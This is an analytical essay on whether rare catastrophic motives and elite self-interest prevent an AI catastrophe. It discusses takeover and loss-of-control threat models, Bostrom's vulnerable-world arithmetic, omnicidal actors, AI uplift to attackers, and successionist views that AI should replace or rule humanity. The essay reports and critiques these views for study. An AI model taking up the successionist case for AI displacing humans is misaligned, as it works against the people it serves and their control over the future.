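# Are people who want an AI catastrophe rare, and does the self-interest of the powerful prevent one?

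## What is the argument from rare motives and elite self-interest?

The argument from rare motives and elite self-interest is a common reason for expecting that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will not end in catastrophe. The argument is that almost nobody wants a catastrophe, and that the people with the power to cause one will take care to avoid it because they would be among its victims.

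Most other reassurances about AI are claims about the technology. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue of such reassurances, lists the views that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work) is impossible or far away, that it could not take over the world, that it would not want to, and that engineers will learn to make it safe in time. A person can doubt all of these and still find the self-interest argument convincing, because it is about people.

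Anna Salamon gave the strongest short statement of the intuition in *Turbo-charging the Mind*, a 2012 episode of the radio show Philosophy Talk. Salamon was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Co-host Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher, had compared superhuman AI to the atomic bomb and said a mess was likely because the technology would emerge in a world that makes a mess of everything. Salamon disagreed, arguing that if the Germans had got the bomb first and taken over the world, somebody would have profited, but "if AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits", according to MIRI's transcript. Salamon concluded that there are therefore plenty of incentives to solve the problem together.

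The argument is strong because it relies on self-interest and doesn't require anyone to care about strangers or future generations. A weapon can help one side win, and the owner of a polluting factory can profit from it while living upwind. If an AI kills everyone, nobody benefits or escapes, so a ruthless dictator has the same selfish reason to prevent it as anyone else.

Taylor replied that people act on what they believe, and they may believe they will profit when they won't. Salamon was not very reassured either. Earlier in the show she had put humanity's chance of avoiding a runaway AI at 40%, "a made-up number with thought behind it". Her reason was that building a superintelligence with human goals looks much harder than building one with arbitrary goals, so the arbitrary kind "might happen anyway" although nobody would want it.

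### Terms

A catastrophic outcome is human extinction, the lasting loss of human control over the future, or lasting severe harm to most people. This is somewhat wider than "existential risk", the usual term in the field. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan described existential risk as the risk of something that limits humanity's possibilities about as drastically as extinction would. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith also counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, though he makes this a separate premise that a reader could reject. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer their own future, whether or not they die.

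The wider definition makes the self-interest argument harder to defend. Salamon was talking about an AI that kills everyone, and almost by definition nobody would benefit from that. If humans survive but lose control, or if most people suffer and some do not, a few people might benefit, or at least expect to.

Elites are the few people whose decisions shape how the world builds and uses advanced AI: company leaders, senior researchers, major investors, heads of government and military leaders. The word implies nothing about their merit.

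It is easy to confuse wanting a catastrophe, accepting one and risking one. A person wants a catastrophe if it is their goal, accepts it if they tolerate it for the sake of something else, and risks it if they take a chance on it while hoping it won't happen, as a speeding driver risks a crash. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* has a category for people who would welcome an AI takeover, and it contains examples of both wanting and accepting. Some think human extinction is good in itself. Others think the moral value of creating superintelligence outweighs the loss of humanity, so they would accept that loss even though they consider it bad.

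People can risk an AI catastrophe without having unusual values. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the strongest driver of the pursuit of superintelligence is the fear of missing out, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. A developer with that motive doesn't want anyone to die. So even good evidence that few people want humanity to end is little help in estimating how many are risking it.

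### The six premises

Carlsmith sets out the case for expecting a catastrophe as a list of numbered premises, each conditional on the ones before it, so that a reader can see exactly where they get off. The case for reassurance can take the same form:

1. Few people want a catastrophic outcome.
2. The powerful would suffer from it too.
3. A selfish person in their position would therefore refuse the risk.
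4. They will recognise the danger in time.
5. They can stop together.
6. There is a point at which somebody decides.

If all six hold, nobody brings about a catastrophe on purpose, and everyone who could bring one about by accident holds back.

Premise 1 concerns motive. Premises 2 to 6 concern the interests of the powerful: what would happen to them, what they know about it, and whether they can act on what they know. Either part can fail while the other holds. If every president and chief executive is careful, but a small group that wants everyone dead gets hold of a sufficiently dangerous system, the motive part fails, and the prudence of the elites matters only so far as it keeps the system out of that group's hands. The interest part fails if nobody wants a catastrophe but one happens because those in charge misjudged the danger or could not agree to stop. Salamon's "might happen anyway"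 describes a case of this second sort, so pointing out that nobody wants a catastrophe does not answer it.

In the interest part of the argument, premise 3 does not automatically follow from premise 2. A person who would suffer from an outcome may still accept some risk of it, as people do when they get into a car knowing it could crash. Whether a selfish person accepts the risk depends on how likely the bad outcome is and what they stand to gain if it doesn't happen.

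Whether self-interest leads powerful people to prevent a catastrophe also depends on how likely they think it is, which is why the argument includes premise 4. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) describes how self-interest can lead some people to act and others to do nothing. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability in all areas.) People who think the risk is large may reason that if nobody else deals with it they must, because otherwise they will die. People who think it is small may reason that it probably won't be very bad for them, and that somebody should take care of it but it need not be them.

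Premise 5 is needed because a leader who holds back would still die in a catastrophe caused by a rival. Salamon did not rely on everyone stopping. She thought that stopping technology was impossible without a global depression, and said that the world needed only the first superintelligence to be good, which "just requires that the winning team do it right". Her version replaces the problem of getting everyone to agree to stop with the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence, which elites do not have to solve in the six-premise version.

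Premise 6 is easy to overlook because the other premises about self-interest assume it. People can refuse a risk only if they face it as a choice at some point. If control passes from humans to machines through many small steps, each reasonable to whoever takes it, there may never be a decision that fear of the result could change.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If someone gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. These figures are illustrative. They don't estimate humanity's chance of survival, because AI might turn out to be easy to control, in which case there would be no catastrophe even if elites were reckless. But someone who finds every premise quite plausible should still take less comfort from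 the self-interest argument by itself than they might expect.

### Joy and the instinct for self-preservation

By 2000, both the idea that self-preservation should protect us from our own machines and the worry that it won't had appeared in print. That year Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called it a landmark and described its main concern as destructive self-replication, meaning technologies that could copy themselves out of control.

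Joy wrote that one would expect "our instinct for self-preservation" to drive people to discuss seriously where technology was taking them. Individuals plainly have this instinct, but he thought the species does not behave as if it did. As evidence, he cited the nuclear age, when people made the danger greater by speaking dishonestly to themselves and to each other. He did not know whether they did so for political reasons, because they chose not to think ahead, or out of irrational fear.

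The same essay gives a hopeful example, the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy says it did so because it realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, and might end up with rogue states or terrorists. This fits the argument's prediction that the powerful will avoid catastrophe out of self-interest. But the Americans had understood the danger in time, and Joy feared that with the newer technologies people would do the right thing only after trying everything else, when it might be too late. He had few doubts about what people want, but serious doubts about premise 4.

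### Muehlhauser's question and the argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, posed this as a research question in a post titled *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He asked whether elite decision-makers would cope with human-level AI and whatever followed it without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. If they would, the people and money that go into preventing an AI catastrophe might do more good elsewhere.

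Muehlhauser wrote down an argument that a hopeful person might make, without endorsing it. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, but added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. He also warned that the argument as stated was rough and not deductively valid.

The argument begins with the claim that elites will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede AI. The reasons given are that the world has dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and spends heavily on climate change, that information is becoming easier to get, and that "personal and tribal selfishness" favours reducing AI risk in a way that it may not favour cutting emissions.

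The next premise is that visible signals will probably precede AI. New ideas often need years of tinkering before they work, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics has mostly risen along smooth curves. As AI approaches, news of machines matching humans should come more often and cover more tasks, and researchers could chart how well AI systems improve themselves. The conclusion is that elites will probably take safety measures.

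The last step in the argument is that things will go fine if leaders take precautions. Leaders can find the best expert opinion with simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The AI designs that are easiest to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Early AIs can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races can be overcome.

Self-interest appears only once in the argument for hope, as one of several grounds for the opening conditional. The rest of the argument depends mostly on foresight and engineering, and none of it concerns people who want a catastrophe. It does include a claim missing from the six premises, that the safety measures will be good enough. People can want very much to survive without knowing how to build a safe machine, so a defender of the self-interest argument has to hold either that the measures will work or that elites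 will stop until they do.

Readers of the post focused on its line about selfishness. One called it obviously false because, as with climate change, the burden of caution falls on whoever is cautious, while the whole world suffers the consequences of recklessness. Another replied that climate change, unlike AI, could be a problem without being likely to kill you or your family. A third remark was that "people only avoid certain sorts of death risks under certain circumstances", with a colleague's motorcycle as evidence.

 

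The penalty is more personal than the penalty for emissions, but it gives a selfish person a reason to hold back only to the extent that their own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Other readers asked who the elites were, since the kind of upheaval AI brings tends to reshuffle the social hierarchy. They also asked whether "just fine" meant fine for everyone or only for the elites.

### Optimists and doubters in 2013

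About two weeks later, Muehlhauser published *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on the question. It quotes Salamon's remark, Joy's essay, and the economist James Miller's warnings that investors and rival states might rush towards a superintelligence they knew was dangerous. It also quotes two people who were fairly hopeful.

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was surprised by how well people avert bad outcomes. Only two nuclear weapons have been used in war, though more than 10,000 exist. An AI catastrophe would harm people alive today, so even those who care nothing for the distant future have a motive to prevent it. Sinick also thought that the powerful tend to be the most rational people, and increasingly so, which would make them the most likely to notice the risk. Critics replied that power is evidence of skill at getting power, and that calling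 AI a global catastrophic risk will not motivate anyone who thinks you can just unplug it.

Sinick's optimistic argument was mainly that humanity would handle the risk about as well as it could, not that the risk was low. People might correctly conclude that building an AI would almost certainly kill everyone and adopt policies to prevent it, but those policies could still fail at some point in the next 10,000 years.

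Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, relied on a different kind of self-interest. Owners have a reason to fix a machine that does not do what they want, even if they do not fear death, because it is a poor product. In his main scenario, it becomes clear, perhaps years in advance, that broadly human-level AI is coming, and researchers and governments turn to safety. Each problem of controlling AI arrives after slightly easier problems with slightly lower stakes. As long as control is unsatisfactory, the incentive to improve it is comparable to the incentive to make the systems more capable. Christiano also listed ways this could go wrong.

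The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that practice on weaker AI systems might do harm. Rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions may all work on an AI of roughly human intelligence but fail on a far more intelligent one. Years of success with these methods would "lull elites into a false sense of security", and by the time they saw the difference, they would have too little time left. Christiano and Dai could therefore agree that elites will respond to the problems in front of them. They disagreed about whether those problems resemble the ones a far more intelligent AI would pose, and that doesn't depend on elites' self-interest.

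Muehlhauser took little comfort from the argument for hope because elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and he expected the elites' safety measures to be insufficient. By the time of *Elites and AI*, his answer was "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more investigation and described the opinions he had collected as merely quotes that he and two interns had happened to find.

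None of his reasons concerns people who want a catastrophe. Dai dealt with them in a parenthesis, where he assumed for the sake of an optimistic scenario that nobody would deliberately build a hostile AI. One reader of Muehlhauser's first post calculated that even if 99.9999999% of humanity learned to get along, seven people would not.

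## How rare are people who want to destroy humanity, and does rarity protect everyone else?

The seven people left over in that calculation were hypothetical, but people who want everyone dead do exist. Writers on the subject call them omnicidal. The argument from rare motives allows for a few of them, so it matters whether a few could destroy humanity.

### Omnicidal agents

In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres published a classification of the agents who might destroy the world on purpose. According to *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres's test for identifying them was whether the person would press a button that instantly killed every human. Most terrorists would not press it. Rebels fighting to free their country, for example, would not want to kill the people they are trying to free.

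Torres described four sorts of people who might press it:

- Believers in a coming apocalypse who want to hasten it. James Ellison, who led a far-right American militia in the 1980s, thought that Christ would return only after a race war, so starting one would bring the return closer.
- People who reach the conclusion through ethics. Strong negative utilitarians hold that only the prevention of suffering matters, and dead people cannot suffer.
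- People who think the Earth would be better off without us, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, on the fringe of the deep ecology movement.
- People with private or eclectic reasons. Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

The classification also has two hypothetical agents that are not human, a superintelligence with the wrong values and hostile extraterrestrials.

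Many of the people in these categories would hesitate over the button. Ellison, for example, meant his race war to have winners. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) mentions RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who would have been content to destroy civilisation. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore separates aims from motives and lists four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal.

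All four aims could lead to a catastrophe as defined earlier, because the definition includes lasting severe harm to most people. But the aims conflict with self-interest to different degrees. Somebody who wants everyone dead has to accept their own death, while somebody who wants an apocalypse with survivors may expect to be one of them.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of an omnicidal group, but it may not have been one. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum must set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. *Who shapes global risk* summarises a milder account of the members' aims by the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed some in prison and some who were free after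 the attack. In his account, they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war, thought the group would help them survive it, and wanted to hold power in Japan and rebuild the world afterwards.

These accounts disagree about whether Aum meant to cause the apocalypse, but in both, the group's leaders expected to fare well in it, so fear for their own lives gave them little reason to hold back.

Apocalyptic language is also a poor guide to what a group wants. Leaders of groups such as ISIS adjust how much they emphasise the end of the world as the group's fortunes change, and use it to recruit members or to keep them in hard times. Counting every group that talks this way would overestimate how many want to destroy humanity.

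The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 comes closer to an omnicidal motive. The bomber, who died in the explosion, followed efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), the belief that life contains so much suffering that it would be better if there were none. Two years earlier, Kallenborn and Ackerman had written that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Efilism is a closely related doctrine, though not quite the same, and someone had now carried out an attack for it.

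Someone who objects to all life, as the bomber did, has no selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe and isn't deterred by the threat of punishment. But the bomber managed to damage only one clinic. The case is good evidence that the motive can be sincere, though it gives very little reason to think that people with this motive can achieve much of what they want.

### Attempts to count them

There is no sound estimate of how many people want to kill everyone. Researchers have collected examples, but these don't show how common such people are. Knutsson pointed out that a list of people who had expressed an urge to kill everyone leaves out those who kept it to themselves.

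The surveys closest to this question measure cruelty. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on "dark" personality traits, uses data on more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries. About 6.4% of them strongly agreed, and another 10.3% agreed, that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About a fifth said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, in which 11–14% agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people.

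Many people in these surveys say they would accept a loss themselves to hurt others, which should make us less confident that self-interest reliably restrains hatred. But the surveys don't measure a wish to end humanity. The first question is about "some people", presumably ones the respondent has a grudge against, and wanting the wicked to suffer in hell requires that they continue to exist.

Surveys cannot measure something this rare, even with a better question. Suppose one person in a million would press Torres's button. A survey of 37,000 people would then include, on average, 0.04 of them, so it would probably include none. Some respondents also joke, misread the question or tick boxes at random. *What is malevolence?* allows for perhaps 4% of answers being insincere, which would be nearly 1,500 people in a survey of that size, and researchers could not tell a real omnicidal respondent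 apart from them.

The remaining argument is from large numbers. The world's roughly 8 billion people vary enormously in their beliefs, misfortunes and mental health. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful have decided that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. That seems to me too obvious to dispute, but "at least a handful" could mean ten people or a hundred thousand.

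### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that rarity may not be enough to protect everyone else. He uses the term apocalyptic residual for actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". This group is wider than Torres's omnicidal agents. Its members may be motivated by ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen, or they may be willing to carry through an extortion plot.

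To show why even a few people willing to cause mass destruction might matter, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials, he thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, without any of them needing the ability to end civilisation alone.

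Bostrom claims that some technologies would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely if states have only a limited ability to stop individuals in advance, the world has only a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives are as varied as they are now. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He regards it as an open question whether any such technology exists to be discovered, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

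The arithmetic behind the worry is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a capable person tries to cause a catastrophe, and *N* the number of capable people. The chance that a given person doesn't try is 1 − *p*. If people decide independently, the chance that none of them tries is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. So the chance that at least one tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom suggests, as a plausible guess rather than a measurement, that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no threat of punishment would deter. The table uses one in a million, and then half that rate.

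| Capable people (N) | P if p is one in a million | P if p is one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Rarity gives good protection when 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, but very little when a million are, even though each person is just as unlikely to try. The risk depends roughly on the product of *p*, the chance that any one person would try, and *N*, the number of people able to. A technology that makes a hundred times as many people capable is therefore about as bad as one that makes people a hundred times as likely to want a catastrophe.

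The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagined 500 people who each had a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is about 99%.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposed using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people with such motives. Bostrom had expected little from changing people's preferences. He estimated that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only about 5% or 10%.

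Nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require. It might take hundreds, as with the easy bombs, or one person might be enough, in which case the residual would have to fall to zero. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between half the present residual and all of it. That range spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, halving the residual therefore removes about a tenth of the risk, and if it covers six, about a twentieth.

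### What the formula leaves out

Most attempts to do something very difficult fail. If *N* is the number of capable people, *p* is the chance that any one of them tries, and *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*. With a million capable people, *p* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, that chance is about 1%, compared with 63% if every attempt succeeded. A person whose attempt would fail 99 times in 100 arguably isn't capable, but a stricter definition of "capable" only moves the uncertainty from *q* to *N*.

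For extinction in particular, *q* is probably tiny at present. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of places where we live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term, though they do not think it impossible.

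They also describe routes that need less skill, such as sabotaging a project to deflect an asteroid or distracting governments from some other danger. A small group might manage that, but sabotaging the project would lead to a catastrophe only if the asteroid was already on its way.

This reasoning also leaves out defences. Police can catch people while they are preparing an attack, and governments can respond after it has begun. When a dangerous technology is new, only the staff of certain laboratories may be able to use it, and Bostrom thinks that screening applicants more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk during that time. Once ordinary people can use it, he sees no general solution short of extremely effective preventive policing.

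Bostrom illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. If it cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1% of global economic output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and he doesn't present his paper as a complete case for building such a system. Still, the example shows that defences against the very few people who want to destroy humanity might be affordable but have serious drawbacks.

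The assumption that people decide independently is also wrong, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose a million capable people belong to 10,000 groups of 100, and everyone in a group thinks alike. If each group has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt is 1%, compared with 63% if each person had that chance independently. But any attempt would involve a hundred people acting together. Imitation also increases the risk, and Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack of a new kind, others would be more likely to think of doing the same.

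People capable of destroying humanity also differ from the general population. Somebody who has spent ten years qualifying for a job in a high-security laboratory has a career to lose, and colleagues who might notice if something was wrong. But a person may learn a dangerous skill because they want to use it. The restraint from careers and colleagues could well be the larger effect when the skill takes years to learn, but I expect the motive for learning it to matter more when it takes an afternoon.

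Finally, *p* needs a time period. One in a million per lifetime is a much smaller risk than one in a million per year. If 10,000 people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt every year, the chance of at least one attempt over fifty years would be about 39%.

### Whether the willing will become able

The best reason for comfort is that people who want to destroy humanity have almost never been able to. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that the ambition of such groups has historically far exceeded their capability. *Who shapes global risk* reports that a search of the literature found no group with both the will and the means to destroy humanity directly.

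A lone person can have almost any motive but can't do much. A group can do more, but its members usually need to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to end the world. A group also has more people who might lose their nerve or talk.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled something similar for biological threats in 2020. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of steps, from having the idea to testing it, evading capture and working on a global scale, and each step takes resources. Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, but they are so much less likely to complete every step that most of the risk comes from the powerful.

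But AI could supply the missing skill. For example, an attacker with a 10% chance of success at each of four steps would have a one in 10,000 chance of completing all four. If help from an AI raised the chance at each step to 50%, the overall chance would be one in 16, which is 625 times higher because the fivefold gains at each step multiply. If AI helped with only three steps and the fourth stayed at 10%, the overall chance would be one in 80.

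AI might also make a group unnecessary. Someone who once had to find and convert several competent people could rely on software instead, so the difficulty of acting alone, which Kallenborn and Ackerman found somewhat reassuring, would no longer offer protection. In the extreme case, they think a superintelligence that did what a terrorist wanted could take over society or exterminate humanity.

Even without AI, dangerous skills were becoming easier to acquire. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an annual biology competition for hundreds of student teams, where the winning entries match what only experienced professionals could do a few years earlier. Experts disagree about the extent of this trend, and some think the threat is overblown because technical obstacles persist. A US National Academies study listed such obstacles but acknowledged that people could overcome most if not all of them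 in time.

By 2025 AI companies were treating this as a practical problem. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In June US prosecutors said that the Palm Springs bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

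We can't infer *N* from either fact, because Anthropic took a precaution without having established that the model was that dangerous, and it isn't clear that the bomber needed the help. But the bomber, who held an omnicidal ideology, did turn to AI for advice when planning the attack. How many others could get useful help depends partly on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and ban users, but it can't do either with copies that people have downloaded.

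So for extinction, the objection holds for now, but only because the people who want to destroy humanity are unable to, and technology is making it easier. How reassuring this is depends on how long they remain unable, since there is no reason to expect their number to fall in the meantime.

### Malevolent leaders

Everything so far concerns people without power. Applying the one-in-a-million figure to presidents, generals and chief executives would be a mistake, because they are not a random sample either, but people who wanted power and were good at getting it.

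Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that some of the traits that make people dangerous also help them gain power. They focus on Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power and fame, so they are more likely to seek powerful positions. In a revolution or a lawless state, people who are reluctant to betray and murder are at a disadvantage. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were directly involved in some of the greatest atrocities in history, all showed such traits.

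A rare trait can be fairly common among rulers if it helps people gain power. If 1% of people have the trait and they are ten times as likely as others to become rulers, about 9% of rulers will have it.

Some evidence points to selection, though it comes from well below the level of rulers. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, cited in *What is malevolence?*, put the prevalence of psychopathy at about 4.5% of the general adult population and 12.9% in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. The figures depend heavily on the measure. With a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour, the general figure falls to 1.2%. Psychopathy also tends to come with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, which make it harder to gain and keep power.

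Even a few dangerous leaders matter because leaders have much more power. If ten people each had a 1% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one would try, about the same as for 100,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. A head of government with an army and a state laboratory is also far more likely to succeed than someone in a garage.

However, malevolent rulers seldom want to kill everyone, since a dictator generally wants people to rule. Althaus and Baumann worry that such a person would ignore warning signs while building advanced AI, make threats that lead to war, or use AI to establish a permanent tyranny. The leader risks a catastrophe without wanting one in the first two cases, but may want the tyranny itself, which would be a catastrophe for everyone else. The argument that few people want a catastrophe is therefore weaker for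 tyranny than for extinction, since wanting to dominate people forever is surely much more common than wanting to kill them all.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge many of the objections critics might raise in their own essay. Historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Power may corrupt people who were ordinary when they gained it. Ideologies such as fascism have plausibly affected history much more than the personalities of individual leaders. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in the connection.

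They reply that personality still makes a difference within an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did much less harm. People with these traits are also more drawn to violent ideologies. I find the Soviet comparison suggestive, but the later leaders inherited a different country, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference was due to character.

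Even if Althaus and Baumann are right, it is hard to see what anyone could do about the problem. Current tests of dark traits rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. They hope for tests that nobody can cheat, but admit that governments might use them to brand opponents as psychopaths. They think democracies plausibly choose more benevolent leaders than other systems do, and note that countries that picked rulers by lot or by birth would at least get rulers no more malevolent, on average, than the population.

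A different criticism is that the search for bad people distracts from dangerous institutions. *Who shapes global risk* cites the researcher Luke Kemp, who argues that large organisations such as militaries, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms create most existential risk, because nobody else has the resources. Their leaders probably don't want to ruin the world, but they accept the danger because their work is profitable and they have competitors. Torres, who began by cataloguing people who want humanity destroyed, now thinks it is necessary to study both individuals and institutions.

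Bostrom makes a related point about nuclear weapons. It would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. It becomes alarming when the situation gives normal people a strong reason to strike, such as fear that an enemy is about to strike first.

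## Who would choose to have AI replace or rule humanity?

Omnicidal attackers and would-be tyrants usually know that most people would regard their success as a disaster. But some people in and around the AI industry favour outcomes that they think would be good and others call catastrophic. They don't hate anyone, several of them are eminent, and most would probably deny that they want a catastrophe. So whether few people want a catastrophic outcome, as premise 1 claims, depends partly on whose description of the outcome is used.

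Critics often conflate successionism with handover. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting authority over society while humans survive, and people now call its supporters handoverists. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguished the two in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". According to *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026), Alexander describes successionists as willing to let AI rule even at the expense of human interests, and handoverists as people who put human interests first but think AI rulers might serve them best. Alexander finds handover plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

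Anyone who accepts human extinction accepts a catastrophe on any reasonable definition. Handover is harder to classify. The definition given earlier includes the lasting loss of human control over the future, so a permanent handover counts as a catastrophe even if everyone lives well afterwards. Supporters of handover could fairly complain that this definition settles the question in advance. Still, even under the kindest AI ruler, people who object to AI rule would lose the ability to reverse the decision.

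### The argument for a successor

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, quotes a Business Insider report of the exchange, which says their disagreement about AI apparently ended their friendship.

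Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* recounts a conversation in which Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a set of extracts from a *Wall Street Journal* essay, summarizes his view as being that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should let the best minds win. Both are other people's accounts of what Page said in conversation, and neither describes him as hoping that anyone will die.

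The reasoning is roughly that a life is valuable because of what happens in the mind, such as experience, understanding and joy. On this view, whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon chips matters no more morally than skin colour does. Machines could one day have far more of what is valuable than humans can, so anyone who holds them back for humanity's sake gives up a greater good for a smaller one, out of loyalty to their own kind.

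Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, gave the *Journal* a more conditional version. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. When the interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Sutton would accept extinction under a condition that may never hold, which is very different from having it as a goal.

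Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about a "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 and bases his case for it on thermodynamics. He argues that matter tends to form arrangements that capture and use up more energy, that life is one such arrangement, and that people should help the process along. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But even if he is right about the physics, the fact that something tends to happen, such as the Sun burning out, is not a reason to hasten it.

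The argument from the value of minds is better, and Alexander takes it seriously. He says he would be more willing to accept AI successors that were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. His main reply is to imagine that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that they keep those rights when more intelligent beings arrive. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force.

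If digital minds matter morally, that is a reason to create some and treat them well. It is a reason to give up on humanity only if there is no room for both, which successionists rarely show. A successionist can answer that every generation gives way to the next, and that AIs would be our descendants in all but biology. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children". But parents usually choose to have children and usually aren't killed by them, so the comparison doesn't justify AIs replacing people without their consent or killing them.

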